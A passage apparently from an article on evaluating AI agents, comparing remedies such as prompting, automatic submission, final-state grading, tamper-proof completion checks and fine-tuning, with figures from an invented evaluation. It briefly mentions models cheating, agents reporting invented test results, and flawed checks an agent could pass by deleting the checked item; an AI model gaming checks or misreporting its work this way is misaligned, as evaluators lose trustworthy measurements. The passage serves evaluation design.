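| Automatic submission at the limit | 48% | Whether the agent knew it had finished |
| Grading the final state | 51% | Whether the agent can deliver and report its work |
| External completion check | 47% | Whether the agent can judge its own work |
| Fine-tuning on the protocol | 63% | Whether training also taught the task |

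The easiest remedy is a clearer prompt. METR's guidelines suggest telling the agent how many tokens remain and reminding it to check its answer. But the evaluator then has to rerun all the episodes, and a gain of 6 points between two sets of 100 episodes could easily be chance. New wording can also change other behavior. For example, METR believes that prompts and task instructions influence how often models cheat.

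Retries and prompts to continue keep an episode going, but the result then applies only to a harness that gives the same help. METR reminds agents to submit when they have nearly used up their tokens, and reports that this causes a late rise in some models' scores, so those agents had work worth submitting but didn't submit it until reminded.

With automatic submission, the harness submits the agent's work when the budget runs out. SWE-agent can submit the current code changes this way. The method suits tasks whose results are saved in files, but in the user-count task there would be no reliable way to identify which number in the log was the answer.

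Grading the final state captures more, because it covers every episode however it ended. In the example, it counts the six working repairs at the limit and three more in episodes that the harness had cut short. It doesn't give those agents a chance to finish incomplete work, and it can't distinguish an honest failure from one with invented test results.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) propose that an agent's step should count as finished only when a separate program, which the agent can't alter, accepts the work. When they tested their own completion checks, they found 47 faulty ones in code that had already passed review. Some accepted the work even when the item to be checked was missing, so an agent could have succeeded by deleting it.

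After repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately broken outputs in the original test set, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced new kinds of defects, the checks accepted 23.3% of the broken outputs. If an agent could submit broken work three times, with an independent 23.3% chance of acceptance each time, it would have a 55% chance of getting at least one submission accepted. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and real mistakes differ from planted ones. An evaluator should still grade the final work with tests that the completion check does not use. The agent also learns from each rejection that its work is wrong, which it might not learn outside the test.

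Fine-tuning comes closest to what someone with a stolen model could do, and METR's guidelines require at least a basic version. But it is also the remedy most likely to change the skill the evaluator wants to measure, as Huq and Madhyastha's training on dialogue games may have done. In the invented evaluation, the trained model scores 63%, 4 points above the repaired score. The difference could come from chance, newly learned skill, or ability hidden in the unexplained episodes. To reduce this ambiguity, the evaluator could train the model only on trivial tasks, such as submitting an answer already in the prompt, then retest it on the program repairs.
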